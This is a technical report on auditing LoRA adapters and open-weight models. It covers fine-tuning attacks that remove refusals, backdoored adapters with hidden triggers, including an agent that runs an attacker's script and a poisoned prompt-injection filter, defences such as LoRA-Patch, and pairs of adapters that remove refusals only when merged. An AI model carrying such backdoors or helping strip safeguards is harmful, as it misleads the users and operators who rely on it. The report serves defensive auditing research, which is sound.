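The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. For some of the models, they first filtered the training text using a list of biology keywords. The strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those classified as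 harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge of weapons-related biology with a public multiple-choice test, but a model could score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge.

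The stress test trained the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers ran it four times, twice with LoRA and twice updating all the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards. The published curves average the four runs, so they don't show how well the filtered models resist LoRA alone.

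The comparison safeguards were versions of circuit breaking, which trains low-rank adapters to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics. This may be the study's most useful result for an operator whose customers train adapters on ordinary business data.

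To restore the missing knowledge with an adapter, an attacker has to fit many facts into it. The adapter's limited size alone is unlikely to prevent this, since the capacity Tan and colleagues estimated for a rank-16 adapter on a model of about this size is enough for several long books.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute, since the test and its datasets reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. No one yet knows how much data a real attacker would need.

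When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model usually found it, so a service that adds web search can supply much of what the filter removed. Fine-tuning combined with such passages defeated every defence they tried. Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. The researchers found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning in models whose developers had filtered out toxic text.

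### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a stress test before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for GPU time, who could continue training the model but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning but didn't specify in their description of the method whether they trained all the weights or an adapter, so the result can't be classified as a test of full fine-tuning or of adapter training.

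The first goal was to stop the model from refusing. Its refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. The second goal was to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the result was more reassuring.

One biology test shows why an audit needs both goals. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score gave no information about what it knew. After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The trained model still fell short of the expert baseline of 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had prepared data specifically for that skill.

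On OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. On four outside tests, it scored about the same as o3. Training on 264 hacking exercises brought no clear gain. In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an exercise without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the attacked model stayed below "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. An auditor would like to make a similar claim about a whole class of adapters, with a stated attacker and budget. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their tests might not have reached the maximum capability an attacker could achieve, including small datasets, simple tools and the possibility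 of restoring the text they had filtered out.

The test also gives some evidence about filtering training data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, one of its closed models. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject entirely, while halving the text on a subject can leave most of its facts in the data at least once. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

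METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the scope to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says this didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI counts nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

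The main disagreement was about the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the comparison with o3 on the published tests, but not how the scores led to the verdict that the model was below "High".

### Training a base to resist tampering

Some developers try to make refusals harder to remove. One well-known method, Tamper-Resistant Safeguards (TAR), simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the base model and adjusts its weights so that those simulated attacks fail. If this worked, an auditor could draw some conclusions about every adapter that users later train on the base.

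The inventors of such methods have reported resistance to thousands of attack steps, but a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best defences held for only several hundred when other researchers tested them. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons partly because Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and skills.

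*TamperBench* confirms both problems. The version of Llama 3 8B Instruct released by TAR's developers had a worst harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Badly formatted answers account for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers account for the rest. Because specific and convincing answers raise the harmfulness score, TAR's lower score may partly reflect the model's lost ability.

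Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three base models, using the default settings from each defence's inventors. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet attackers could still raise the average harmfulness score to 0.70 or more.

The defences worked better against a smaller attack. In one test, the researchers limited the LoRA attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data and tuned the defences against it. A defence called Booster then reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. After the full LoRA attack, every version still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

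A developer could truthfully report that Booster on Qwen3-8B resisted the LoRA attacks it faced at 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. That result might be useful for a managed service that controls how long customers train and what data they use, but it means little for a public hub, where anyone can keep training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that such defences are vulnerable to simple attacks.

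### Protecting the adapter

Another approach leaves the base unchanged and aims to keep each adapter safe. In 2025, Li, Si and colleagues presented SaLoRA, a version of low-rank adaptation meant to preserve the base's safety alignment during training. *Safe LoRA* has a similar aim, but Hossain and colleagues class it as a method that repairs a model's weights after training.

In one test in *Safe LoRA*, training on a purely harmful dataset raised a model's harmfulness score to 4.66. With Safe LoRA applied, the score was 0.003 below the original model's. For scale, another defence in the same comparison scored 1.064, with attacks succeeding on 1.21% of prompts. Safe LoRA only slightly reduced performance on a more ordinary task, summarising dialogues. The original model scored 34%, normal fine-tuning raised this to about 50%, and the version with Safe LoRA scored 49.04%.

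These results don't show that the base is safe against all adapters, because an attacker can train an adapter without the defence. Hossain and colleagues note that methods of this kind need someone to control fine-tuning centrally, which is possible at a commercial service but not for weights that anyone can download. An operator who hosts other people's adapters can't control how they were made, but could require a repair step before loading them.

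An operator that used Safe LoRA to repair a customer's adapter would serve a different update from the one the customer uploaded, so it would have to test the repaired version for both safety and usefulness. It would also have to consider attacks the defence wasn't designed for. Li and colleagues found that a defence for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another stage, and that its success also depends on the model. A good result for Safe LoRA on one harmful dataset therefore doesn't show that it would remove a backdoor from an adapter somebody else had built.

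## Experiments with backdoors hidden in adapters

Tests of fine-tuned models mostly use ordinary requests, so they can miss an adapter that causes harm only when the input contains a trigger. Researchers study such adapters by building them with triggers they choose and comparing the model's answers with and without the trigger. They have found that an adapter can carry a backdoor and still do its advertised task about as well as a clean one.

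### A genuine base and a dishonest adapter

The experiments use much the same threat model, which Lelle (2026) sets out in detail in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. An attacker trains an adapter for a useful task, controls everything about the training, and publishes the adapter on a hub under any description they like. The attacker can't alter the victim's software or the base, because the base's weights are public and anyone can verify them with a checksum. The victim downloads the adapter and applies it to the genuine base. The victim can read the adapter's weights and try any input, but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger.

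The attacker may type the trigger into a service that uses the adapter, or the victim may type it by accident if it is a common phrase. Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) add in *The Philosopher's Stone* that an attacker could recommend the phrase in the adapter's description or plant it in a document that the victim asks the model to process.

| | Input without the trigger | Input with the trigger |
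|---|---|---|
| Base alone | normal answer | normal answer |
| Base with backdoored adapter | normal answer | attacker's chosen answer |

A base audit covers only the top row of this table, and an ordinary accuracy test of the adapted model covers only the bottom left cell. Both can pass, and both results can be correct, because the backdoor affects only the bottom right cell. Even an auditor who knew the trigger would not find the backdoor by trying it on the base, because the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer is in ΔW.

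### Poisoned assistants and agents

Dong and colleagues believe theirs was the first study of this threat to language models. They made rank-8 adapters for LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights, and for ChatGLM2, a Chinese and English model with 6 billion.

In one experiment, the largest LLaMA model worked as an agent that could run commands on a computer. When a user asked it to install a popular code editor, the backdoored agent downloaded and ran a script from an address the attacker had chosen. The researchers used a harmless script. The most effective adapter produced a working command for 86% of the 100 rewordings they tested, and never for unrelated requests.

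The attacks were less successful in a second experiment, in which the agent sent phishing emails. The planted link appeared in at most 63% of the responses, and the method that produced the 86% result did not work at all. Dong and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions in the email tool may have interfered.

A backdoor in a medical adapter for ChatGLM2 worked more consistently. Its trigger was a request for an effective drug, which a patient might well type. Trained on about 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the adapted model recommended the attacker's drug more than 92.5% of the time when a question contained the trigger.

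GPT-4 and 30 volunteers also compared answers from backdoored and clean models, and overall the backdoored ones did about as well or better. The researchers tried analysing the adapter's weights, scanning for suspicious prompts and retraining the model, but none of these defences was fully effective.

### One malicious adapter, many hosts

An attacker can exploit the popularity of an existing adapter by adding a backdoor to it, even without its training data. Dong and colleagues also made heavily poisoned adapters and added their updates to models that other people had fine-tuned from LLaMA, such as Alpaca and Vicuna. The combined models kept their capabilities and gained the backdoor.

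In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of adapter reuse on Llama 2 7B. One of their backdoors made the model mention Amazon in answers to questions about OpenAI. The table shows how often this happened with a mathematics adapter, and the model's score on a mathematics test. The base model alone scored 27.7% on that test.

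| Configuration | Answers with "Amazon" | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter | 0% | 30.2% |
| Backdoor trained into the adapter | 92.5% | 29.9% |
| Ready-made backdoor adapter merged into the clean one | 90% | 29.9% |
| Backdoored adapter merged with a clean coding adapter | 80% | 30.5% |
| Backdoored adapter moved to Llama 2 Chat | 60% | 30.4% |
| Backdoored adapter without its feed-forward part | 35% | 30.5% |

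The third row is the most important for reuse because the attacker trains the backdoor once and can then merge it into other people's adapters without further training. The percentages for "Amazon" are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

Other attacks lost more of their effect when reused. A second backdoor made answers about a politician more negative. It lowered a positivity score from 76 to 32 out of 100 when Liu and colleagues trained it into the mathematics adapter, but only to 51 when they merged it in. The "Amazon" backdoor in a coding adapter worked on 85% of questions on the original base and 15% on Llama 2 Chat. A backdoor can still work, though unreliably, when its adapter is used on a different base, so an auditor who finds an adapter on the wrong base can't assume that the mismatch has disabled a backdoor.

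The last row suggests that the backdoor depended mostly on the feed-forward matrices, since removing them from the adapter weakened the backdoor without hurting performance on mathematics. Lelle found something similar by another method. In one backdoored Qwen adapter, replacing the output of a single feed-forward projection with a clean adapter's output, across four middle-to-late layers, cut attack success from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in an attention projection never brought it below 47%. Neither study shows that a backdoor must be in the feed-forward part, because an attacker can choose which matrices to adapt.

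*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the later published version of the Llama 2 study, explains why attackers might prefer adapters to whole models. People rarely adopt a complete model from an unknown publisher, but they are more willing to try an unendorsed adapter because doing so takes almost no effort. *JailbreakLoRA* notes that training an adapter for an attack and for several useful tasks at once can make the goals interfere with each other. This is a problem for attackers because people adopt adapters for their skills.

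Adapters can also put backdoors in image generators. *When LoRA Betrays* reports a 99.8% success rate for adapters that produce a picture of the attacker's choice when the prompt contains a trigger word. These adapters also leave the base model's weights unchanged.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Lelle measured how little poisoned data an attack needs. The adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. To the 546 clean training examples, Lelle added up to 50 poisoned ones, which taught the filter to label an injection "benign" if it contained a certain citation of an RFC (a numbered document about internet standards).

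The test set had 116 prompts, of which 60 were injections. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, the trigger got all 60 injections past the filter. On the prompts without the trigger, accuracy was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, it was 94.8%, a difference of one prompt. An operator who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject either adapter.

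The table shows attack success for two sizes of Qwen with rank-16 adapters. Figures marked with an asterisk come from a single training run, and the others are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned examples | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |

On the smaller model, attack success rises steeply but unevenly between 15 and 25 examples. It averaged 79% with 21 examples and 69% with 22, because individual runs varied widely in this range. Lelle attributes the variation to which injections were poisoned, although each run also changed the adapter's random starting values and the order of the data. The averages were 92% with 23 examples and 94% with 24. The 100% success rate with 25 examples comes from one run, so "more than 90%" is a safer estimate.

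The larger Qwen needed fewer poisoned examples, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 97% or higher. On Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, 25 poisoned examples gave an average attack success of 71% over three runs. Two of the runs produced an effective backdoor, while the third reached only about 30% attack success.

Attack success also depended on rank. With 25 poisoned examples on Qwen 1.5B, it averaged 53% at rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Lelle kept α at 16 throughout, so the scaling factor α/r was 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. The attack was therefore weaker at rank 8 even though the scaling factor was largest there. Accuracy on the filter's main task was almost the same at every rank.

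This doesn't make limiting rank a good defence. A filter that lets through half of the injections carrying a trigger is already inadequate, and Lelle did not test whether more poisoned examples would make up for the lower rank.

### Why the trigger is hard to guess

An auditor who suspects a backdoor could add phrases to test prompts and see whether any change the answers. Lelle tried this with about 40 phrases to find out whether the backdoor responded only to the exact trigger. The table shows attack success for adapters trained on 25 poisoned examples. The Llama figures are averages over the two runs that produced an effective backdoor.

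| Phrase added to the injection | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger used in training | 100% | 94% |
| Other RFC citations, with a section number | 92% | 24% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 25% |
| Citations of other standards, with a section number | 20% | 46% |
| Citations of other standards, without a section number | 16% | 57% |
| Rare, meaningless phrases | 3% | 21% |

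The adapted Qwen model learned to respond to "RFC" and a number. Citations of other standards rarely triggered the backdoor, even when they had the same form. Lelle had expected the model to learn a general pattern of any technical authority followed by a section number.

The adapted Llama model was trained on the same examples but responded to a different part of the trigger, its first word, "per". Phrases that began with lowercase "per" worked about 90% of the time or more, and phrases that didn't begin with those letters worked 6% to 10% of the time. One of the meaningless phrases began with "perfunctory" and worked 85% to 90% of the time, because Llama's software splits that word into fragments and the first is "per". This phrase accounts for most of the 21% in the last row. Lelle could not explain why the two models responded to different parts of the trigger.

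A second trigger, worded like an official authorisation and made mostly of common English words, hardly generalised beyond close variants. On Qwen 1.5B, the trigger itself succeeded 79% of the time on average, and close variants succeeded 58% to 70% of the time. No other category of phrase exceeded 3%.

It can help an auditor that a backdoor also responds to wording related to its trigger. Any RFC citation, for example, would probably have exposed the first Qwen backdoor. But the auditor has to test a related phrase without knowing what the trigger is, and a list of phrases that works for one base may fail on another. A list of citations, authority claims and nonsense phrases would have missed the second trigger. Lelle's behavioural detector has the same weakness, because its success depends on how close the test phrases are to the trigger.

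Trying more phrases takes more computing. Testing 40 phrases on 60 injections requires 2,400 answers for one adapter, or 2.4 million for a thousand. If none of the phrases has any effect, the auditor has ruled out only those phrases and their close variants, for that adapter on that base.

### A defence without the trigger

A backdoor can be hard to neutralise even when its trigger is known. Liu and colleagues trained a "defensive" adapter on normal answers to questions containing their trigger. Merging it with the backdoored adapter reduced the share of answers mentioning Amazon from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the training data reduced the share further, but not to zero.

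*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't need the trigger. It targets backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests, and it relies on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. The defender runs harmful and harmless prompts, none containing the trigger, through both the trusted base and the adapted model. In each layer, the refusal direction is the difference between the average internal vectors for the two kinds of prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, a clean adapter moved this direction moderately away from the base's, and five backdoored adapters moved it further.

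The defence leaves the weights alone and adds a correction to the internal vector h in each of the last eight layers while the model is answering:

h′ = h + 1.1·b + 0.6·o

Here b is the base's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b. Both have length 1. The first term pushes the model towards refusing as the base would, and the second adjusts the push to suit the adapted model.

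Huo and colleagues tested five known backdoor attacks, including a fixed trigger word, a trigger made of several parts, and a set of alternative triggers. They trained the adapters on school mathematics data, 5% of which was poisoned. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Base | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77% | 39% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
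| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74% | 40% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78% | 50% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

The other three defences compared left average attack success between 72% and 80%. LoRA-Patch did better, but at least 40% of triggered requests still succeeded on average. On Llama 3 8B, attack success ranged from 22% for the fixed trigger word to 56% for an attack that makes the model behave as if it had received a hidden instruction. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average, but by more in some cases, such as from 75% to 67% against the multi-part trigger on Llama 3 8B.

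With adapters trained on common-sense questions, the defence barely reduced accuracy but was less effective on two of the base models. Average attack success fell from 75% to 60% on Llama 3.1, and from 79% to 71% on Mistral.

The correction must be placed carefully, because applying it to the middle layers reduced both attack success and accuracy to zero. An operator who adopted the method would also add a new component to the deployed configuration, and this component pushes every answer towards refusal. The main tests measure accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions, so they wouldn't show whether the model had begun to decline legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as medicine.

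An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters to keep their refusal directions close to the base model's. The defence then reduced attack success by an average of 22% in relative terms, down from 56%. With the fixed trigger word, 61% of attacks succeeded despite the defence, compared with 21% when the attacker had not prepared for it.

LoRA-Patch also has no obvious way to stop a backdoor unrelated to refusal. Lelle's trigger changes a label and Liu and colleagues' trigger inserts a brand name, and a model can do either without complying with a harmful request. Huo and colleagues did not test such attacks. An audit of the base does have a practical use for their method, which takes the base's refusal direction as its reference. That reference might be unreliable if the base had a backdoor, a case they exclude from their study.

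### Larger models and adapters in circulation

The largest model in these language experiments has 33 billion weights and dates from 2023, and Lelle's main results come from a model with 1.5 billion. Lelle found that the larger Qwen needed fewer poisoned examples, and Dong and colleagues found the larger LLaMA models easier to backdoor than the smallest. These results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer. Size is not the only factor, though, since ChatGLM2, with 6 billion weights, was easier to backdoor than any of the LLaMA models.

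The success of other attacks also depends heavily on the model. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to transfer between languages. Earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models, but it failed completely in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. They also found that attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on recent open models than on older ones. A success rate measured on one base model is therefore a poor estimate for another.

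The tasks and triggers were artificial too. Lelle used one dataset of short prompts and two triggers, and each attack success rate came from at most 60 injections. The researchers also knew every trigger in advance, so they could measure how well each attack worked, which an auditor with an unfamiliar adapter can't do.

None of the experiments estimates how many public adapters contain backdoors, because the researchers built the backdoored adapters themselves. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its recommendation, searched a platform that lists reported vulnerabilities. They found no Trojan adapters there, but someone has to notice a backdoor before it can be reported, and people who rely on accuracy tests are unlikely to notice one of this kind.

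## What happens when adapters are combined

Someone who wants a medical assistant that also writes good code can load a medical adapter and a coding adapter together. This creates another model, and tests of each adapter alone don't establish how it behaves. Combining adapters can unintentionally damage the model's ordinary skills. In one experiment, the model kept the base's refusals with either of two adapters alone but lost most of them with both.

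### Adding the updates

The usual way to combine two adapters is to add their weight updates. Each adapted matrix then becomes

W = W₀ + λ₁·ΔW₁ + λ₂·ΔW₂

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each adapter acts, with 1 being the strength its maker intended. The sum of two rank-16 updates can have rank up to 32, so the combined update can fall outside a class of adapters that an auditor has defined by rank.

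Loading adapter 2 at full strength adds ΔW₂·x to the output that adapter 1 would have produced for an input x. *SeqLoRA* (2026), a paper on combining image adapters, calls this extra term crosstalk and points out that it doesn't cancel exactly for typical inputs.

Crosstalk in one layer can also affect later layers. Suppose that adapter 1 changes only an early matrix W₁, by an amount P, and adapter 2 changes only a later matrix W₂, by an amount Q. If nothing happens between the two matrices, the pair computes

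(W₂ + Q)(W₁ + P) = W₂W₁ + W₂P + QW₁ + QP

Testing each adapter alone covers the effects of W₂P (adapter 1) and QW₁ (adapter 2), but not QP, which exists only when both adapters are present. If Q responds only to a vector that P adds, adapter 2 has no effect when tested alone.

A pair of adapters can fail even without such a term. Suppose that, for a harmful request, the model's score for starting a refusal is 3 units higher than its score for starting an answer, and each adapter reduces this lead by 2. The model still refuses with either adapter alone. Together, the adapters reduce the lead by 4, so the answer scores 1 unit higher than the refusal and the model complies.

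Serving many adapters from one base, as Punica and S-LoRA do, doesn't cause this mixing as long as each request uses only one adapter.

Some systems combine adapters for each request. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that selects 20 adapters for each input, weights them by relevance and adds their outputs. About 16% of the selected pairs had updates pointing in partly opposite directions, and the paper cites this as evidence that destructive interference is not a dominant effect. Its evidence comes from performance on ordinary tasks. Such a system is hard to audit because the deployed configuration changes with the prompt. A pool of 100 adapters contains about 5 × 10²⁰ different sets of 20, without counting the different ways to weight each set.

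### Accidental damage to ordinary skills

Aharon and colleagues added four public adapters to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: one each for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. All four had passed the checks for a matching base and a non-negligible update. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). TIES is a merging method that discards the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change a weight in opposite directions.

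| Configuration | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Four adapters, full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Four adapters, half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| Four adapters, 0.3 strength | 67.5 | 59.8 | 17.4 |
| Four adapters, TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |

At full strength, the combination lost 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. Halving the strength recovered almost all of the lost GSM8K points but left HumanEval 6.7 points below the base. Reducing the strength further, to 0.3, raised the HumanEval score but gave a lower GSM8K score than half strength. The GSM8K difference may be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Still, an auditor who has tested a combination at one strength can't assume that a weaker version will score between that result and the base.

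Adding up the adapters' individual effects gives almost exactly the measured GSM8K loss, but the same calculation fails on Mistral 7B. Used alone, the code adapter changed the GSM8K score by −2.2 points, mathematics by −4.7, general language by −5.3 and medicine by +1.6, for a total of −10.6. On Mistral 7B, a mathematics adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and a general adapter lowered it by 13.3. These add up to a loss of 10.4 points, but combining the two adapters lowered the score by 5.1.

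In another comparison, the adapters' combined effect differed much more from the sum of their separate effects. Before checking their adapters, Aharon and colleagues used a set of four that had two defective adapters in place of the code and medical ones. One of the two had almost no effect, and the other was the adapter made for Llama 3. This set scored 49.1% on GSM8K, compared with 61.5% for the four checked adapters in the same round of tests. Aharon and colleagues attribute essentially all of this further 12-point loss to the wrong-base adapter. When they ran all six adapters together, the score fell to 36.7%. Adding the sound code and medical adapters to the defective set therefore lowered the score by another 12 points, although their separate effects on the base nearly cancel out.

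A user can also subtract an adapter by giving it a negative strength. In a search for better settings, Aharon and colleagues found that the mathematics adapter worked best at −0.5, which raised the combination's GSM8K score from 60.3% to 67.2%. Subtraction reduces safety if the adapter is meant to make the model more cautious. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting a safety update from a safety-trained model can produce an unaligned one. An auditor who approves an adapter therefore has to specify the sign and size of its scaling.

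These experiments tested mathematics and programming, not refusals. According to the survey, merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of their components has, but the size of a drop in GSM8K score does not indicate how often this happens.

### What merging public adapters achieves

Operators would have a strong reason to accept the extra testing if combining public adapters reliably made models better. To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues merged adapters from their pool of 958 and compared the results with a new adapter trained on the 100 examples per task that they used for tuning. The table shows average accuracy over their 62 tasks. The last column shows the results when the merge includes the new adapter.

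| Method | Public adapters only | With the new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 30 random adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub, one strength per adapter | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging, one strength per matrix | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' own method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

The base scored 46.7% without any adapter, and the new adapter alone scored 65.7%. Tuned merging therefore scores much higher than the base alone, but at most about two points higher than a user could get by training a new adapter on the same examples.

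Most of that small gain may not come from the public adapters' skills. When Liu and colleagues replaced the numbers in 30 of them with random values and merged them with the new adapter, the result scored 67.2%, close to the best method in the table. They suggest that merging mainly keeps the model from fitting the 100 examples too closely. They also trained their own adapters on related tasks. These did transfer useful skills, but the benefit disappeared as they removed the most relevant adapters.

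*Position* (2025), which argues for a pause in research on recycling adapters, gives a theoretical reason for such disappointing results. It concludes that when adapters have each learned one fact, adding their updates should not be expected to produce the ability to answer a question that requires chaining those facts together.

An auditor can also learn little from an accuracy score about what went into a merge, since merging random numbers in place of real adapters can give nearly the same score. A tuned merge of 30 adapters can have 6,720 settings, one strength per adapter for each of Llama's 224 adaptable matrices. Retuning them for another task produces a new configuration, even though the list of adapters is the same.

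### When updates add cleanly

Adapters can sometimes be combined without damage. In *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition*, Li, Xiang and Guo (2026) added two adapters to a model that generates video with sound. One lets the model produce a clip in successive chunks, and the other, taken from a public release, cuts the number of processing steps from 50 to four. The combined model kept the image quality of the slow original and ran at about 26 frames per second. They also compared it with two models that learned the same abilities one after the other, in opposite orders. The combined model did better than one of these on most measures, but worse than the other at lip synchronisation.

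Li and colleagues had predicted that the updates would not interfere. Both are tiny, at 0.15% and 0.28% of the size of the weights they change, and they push the layers' outputs in nearly perpendicular directions. For small updates, the extra loss from combining them is approximately

Δ₁ᵀ·H·Δ₂

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ list all the numbers in each update, and H describes how the loss curves around the base's weights. If this product is zero, the losses add.

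An auditor could calculate such a term, but only for one measure of loss at a time. Two adapters might have no interaction on video quality and a strong one on refusals, because H differs between the two measures. Adapters with perpendicular updates can also still interact through H. Aharon and colleagues modified their four checked adapters so that each wrote only in output directions the earlier ones had not used. This raised the GSM8K score only from 61.5% to 63.5%, still well below the base model's score.

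Some makers may also want their adapters to fail when combined with others. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) proposes a way to discourage unauthorised merging, and recommends a notice that the release is meant to be used alone. Good results for such an adapter alone would be a particularly poor guide to how it behaves when merged.

### Two adapters that remove refusals together

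*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes an attack that depends on combining adapters. The attacker uploads two adapters that each appear harmless and useful on their own, and may recommend using them together. Once a user adds both to the base, the model complies with ordinary harmful requests, without needing a trigger in the prompt.

Ding tested pairs of adapters on three base models. The table shows how often one of them, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, gave harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Ding used two automatic classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own, to assess the answers.

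| Configuration | AdvBench, Llama Guard | AdvBench, classifier | HarmBench, Llama Guard | HarmBench, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Writing-style adapter | 0% | 0% | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| Mathematics adapter | 0% | 0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Both adapters | 100% | 91.1% | 95.3% | 68.6% |

The AdvBench results are more dramatic, but Ding also used AdvBench requests to build the pair of adapters, so HarmBench is probably a better guide to unfamiliar requests. The two judges' scores on HarmBench differ considerably, but both show a large increase. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B followed the same pattern, with 80% to 98% harmful compliance on AdvBench when both adapters were present.

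An ordinary skills test would not have revealed the problem even in the combined model. Qwen scored 73.4% on MMLU without the adapters and 74.2% with both. The weight-based scanners that Ding tried did not single out either adapter.

To check whether any merge would have this effect, Ding paired each adapter with an unrelated coding adapter. The base appears to have been Llama 3 8B, since the baseline scores match. Harmful compliance on HarmBench, as measured by its classifier, was 16.4% when the coding adapter was combined with the style adapter and 4.3% when it was combined with the mathematics adapter, compared with 60.5% for the colluding pair. The failure therefore depended on the particular combination. But the coding adapter alone raised harmful compliance from 5.6% to 16.0%, so the "benign" control was less safe than the base. Because Ding used only one unrelated adapter, the test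 can't show how often an accidental pair would make the model unsafe.

Lowering the adapters' strength may not be a reliable defence. Ding measured how likely the Llama model was to give harmful answers at different adapter strengths, and infers that the effect would survive small changes in strength. Each adapter alone also made harmful answers somewhat more likely, though not enough to stop the model refusing. An auditor who measured these probabilities might notice a warning sign that counting refusals would miss, but would also need to know how much ordinary adapters shift the probabilities.

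*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports a similar effect in merged language models, where harmful responses rose from 1.9% to as much as 85.4% even though the source models seemed safe individually.

These attacks matter most where someone screens adapters before others can use them. A person running an open model at home can remove its refusals more simply, with one adapter or by editing the weights. But if a hosted service tests each upload separately and lets customers combine them, two adapters that are harmful only when combined could pass tests that would stop a single harmful adapter.

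### How many combinations need testing

Ding argues that checking every combination is computationally intractable. A hub with 10,000 adapters has 49,995,000 possible pairs, about 167 billion possible groups of three, and 2¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets. Larger groups also need checking, because Ding made sets of three and four adapters that together removed refusals, although each adapter was safe alone.

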